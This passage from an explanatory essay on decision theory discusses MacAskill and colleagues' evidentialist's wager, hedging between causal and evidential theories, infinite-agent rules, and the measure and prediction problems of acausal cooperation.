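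Their main example is Newcomb's problem with doses of a cure for a fatal disease in place of money. Box A contains one dose, and box B contains either ten or none, depending on the prediction. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Evidential theory assigns these expected numbers of lives saved:

- Taking only B: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
- Taking both: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1

Evidential theory favours taking only B by 8.8 lives, while causal theory favours taking both by one life. With a 99 per cent credence in causal theory and 1 per cent in evidential theory, the weighted stakes are 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 lives for taking both and 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives for taking only B, so you should take both.

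If other altruists face the same choice and are perfect copies of you, each adds another 0.088 to the case for taking only B, and eleven of them are enough to reverse the decision. The case for taking both stays at 0.99, because your choice has no effect on theirs.

The correlation can be much weaker. If your taking only B makes each of the others just one percentage point more likely to do the same, each adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the evidential stakes, before you apply your 1 per cent credence. For the two sides to balance, those stakes must reach 99 lives:

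8.8 + 0.088n = 99, so n = 1,025.

You should take only B if there are more than 1,025 such agents. MacAskill and colleagues compare this number with Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives. If only one in a trillion of those people faced a similar choice and were this correlated with you, there would be 10,000 such agents.

The calculation assumes that people should hedge between decision theories, giving a theory more weight when more is at stake under it. MacAskill and colleagues defend this with a case where you can pay $5 for a book from the future that proves which theory is correct. Buying the book seems sensible when lives are at stake. Yet it is a waste of money according to each theory, since you could just follow that theory without the book. The purchase makes sense only if you should allow for your uncertainty between the theories.

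The calculation also assumes that the two theories value a life equally, which is reasonable because they disagree only about which probabilities to use. But hedging needs a rule for combining the theories, and people can be uncertain about that rule too. They might then need another rule for that uncertainty, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and leave open whether people should hedge at all.

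### Opposite choices and infinite numbers

Some distant agents might be less likely to take only B if you do. Suppose that if you take only B, 10,000 agents are one percentage point more likely to do the same and 12,000 are one point less likely. The 2,000 extra agents in the second group reduce the evidential value of taking only B by 2,000 × 0.088 = 176 lives, far more than the 8.8 you would gain yourself. Evidential theory then recommends taking both boxes.

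MacAskill and colleagues reply that this changes what evidential theory recommends but does not make its stakes small. An exact balance between the two groups would be a remarkable coincidence, and unless you have some reason to think you are unusual, you should expect people who resemble you to choose as you do. That is reasonable when everyone faces the same boxes and wants to save lives, but less reassuring when distant agents have other goals. If an evil twin makes the same choice as you but gives the proceeds to a harmful cause, the perfect match between your choices counts against making that choice.

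If there are infinitely many agents, ordinary arithmetic makes the wager useless, because ten doses for each agent come to the same infinite total as one dose each. MacAskill and colleagues address this with a rule from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. Under this rule, one act is better than another if its expected value is higher in every sufficiently large region centred on the agent. If agents whose choices match yours always outnumber the others in large enough regions, evidential theory favours taking only B by a margin that grows without limit as the regions expand, while causal theory's margin stays at one life.

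Any positive credence in evidential theory, even 10⁻¹⁰⁰, is then enough, because some region is large enough to make up for so small a credence. This is fanaticism about decision theories, and anyone who limits how much value can affect a decision, or ignores sufficiently small credences, can refuse the wager. Bostrom notes that counting one's copies together has an advantage, because it gives saving a child infinite stakes and so lets it compete with bizarre schemes that have a tiny chance of producing an infinite good. The advantage disappears if some infinities are larger than others and take priority over them.

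Arntzenius's rule also conflicts with the Pareto principle. We could rearrange the universe so that the people saved by agents who choose the opposite way are always nearer to you, without changing anyone's welfare. The rule would then favour taking both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues cite work by Amanda Askell showing that anyone who accepts the Pareto principle and some other plausible assumptions must also accept that many infinite worlds are incomparable. They therefore limit their conclusion about infinite worlds to people who want to avoid widespread incomparability.

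### Counting agents and predicting them

These arguments depend on a measure over universes, regions or agents, and on beliefs about what other reasoners, or the same reasoner with different evidence, will choose.

| Argument | What it needs a measure for | What it needs to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Value density | Choosing the regions to average over | Nothing, unless copies act as one agent |
| Trading away a small universe | The odds of a large universe before the evidence came in | Whether you would keep the bargain in a large universe |
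| Influence on richer universes | The weight of each universe that contains or models us | How its inhabitants or machines would respond to our choices |
| Evidential cooperation | The average correlation with agents of each kind | How much your choice tells you about each agent's choice |
| The evidentialist's wager | The number or density of agents facing similar choices | Whether they choose as you do or the opposite way |

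An error in either input can reverse a decision. In the example with a million agents, suppose the average shift of 0.1 percentage points among agents with other values came from half of them shifting by 0.2 points and the rest not at all. If the universe contains infinitely many of both kinds, we could count the same agents, with the same correlations with you, in an order where only one in ten shifts. This change of measure would lower the average shift to 0.02 points and the value of cooperating from $30.33 to about $6.60, well below the $21 from spending the money on your own values.

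Predicting a distant agent involves logical uncertainty. If the agent is a deterministic program, its code and inputs already determine whether it cooperates, and your choice is evidence about that only while you don't know the answer. If you worked out what the program does, you would have no reason under evidential decision theory to cooperate for the sake of its help. An agent that wants the benefits of cooperation may therefore have to commit to a policy before it can predict its partners too well, just as it has to commit before it computes Omega's digit of pi.
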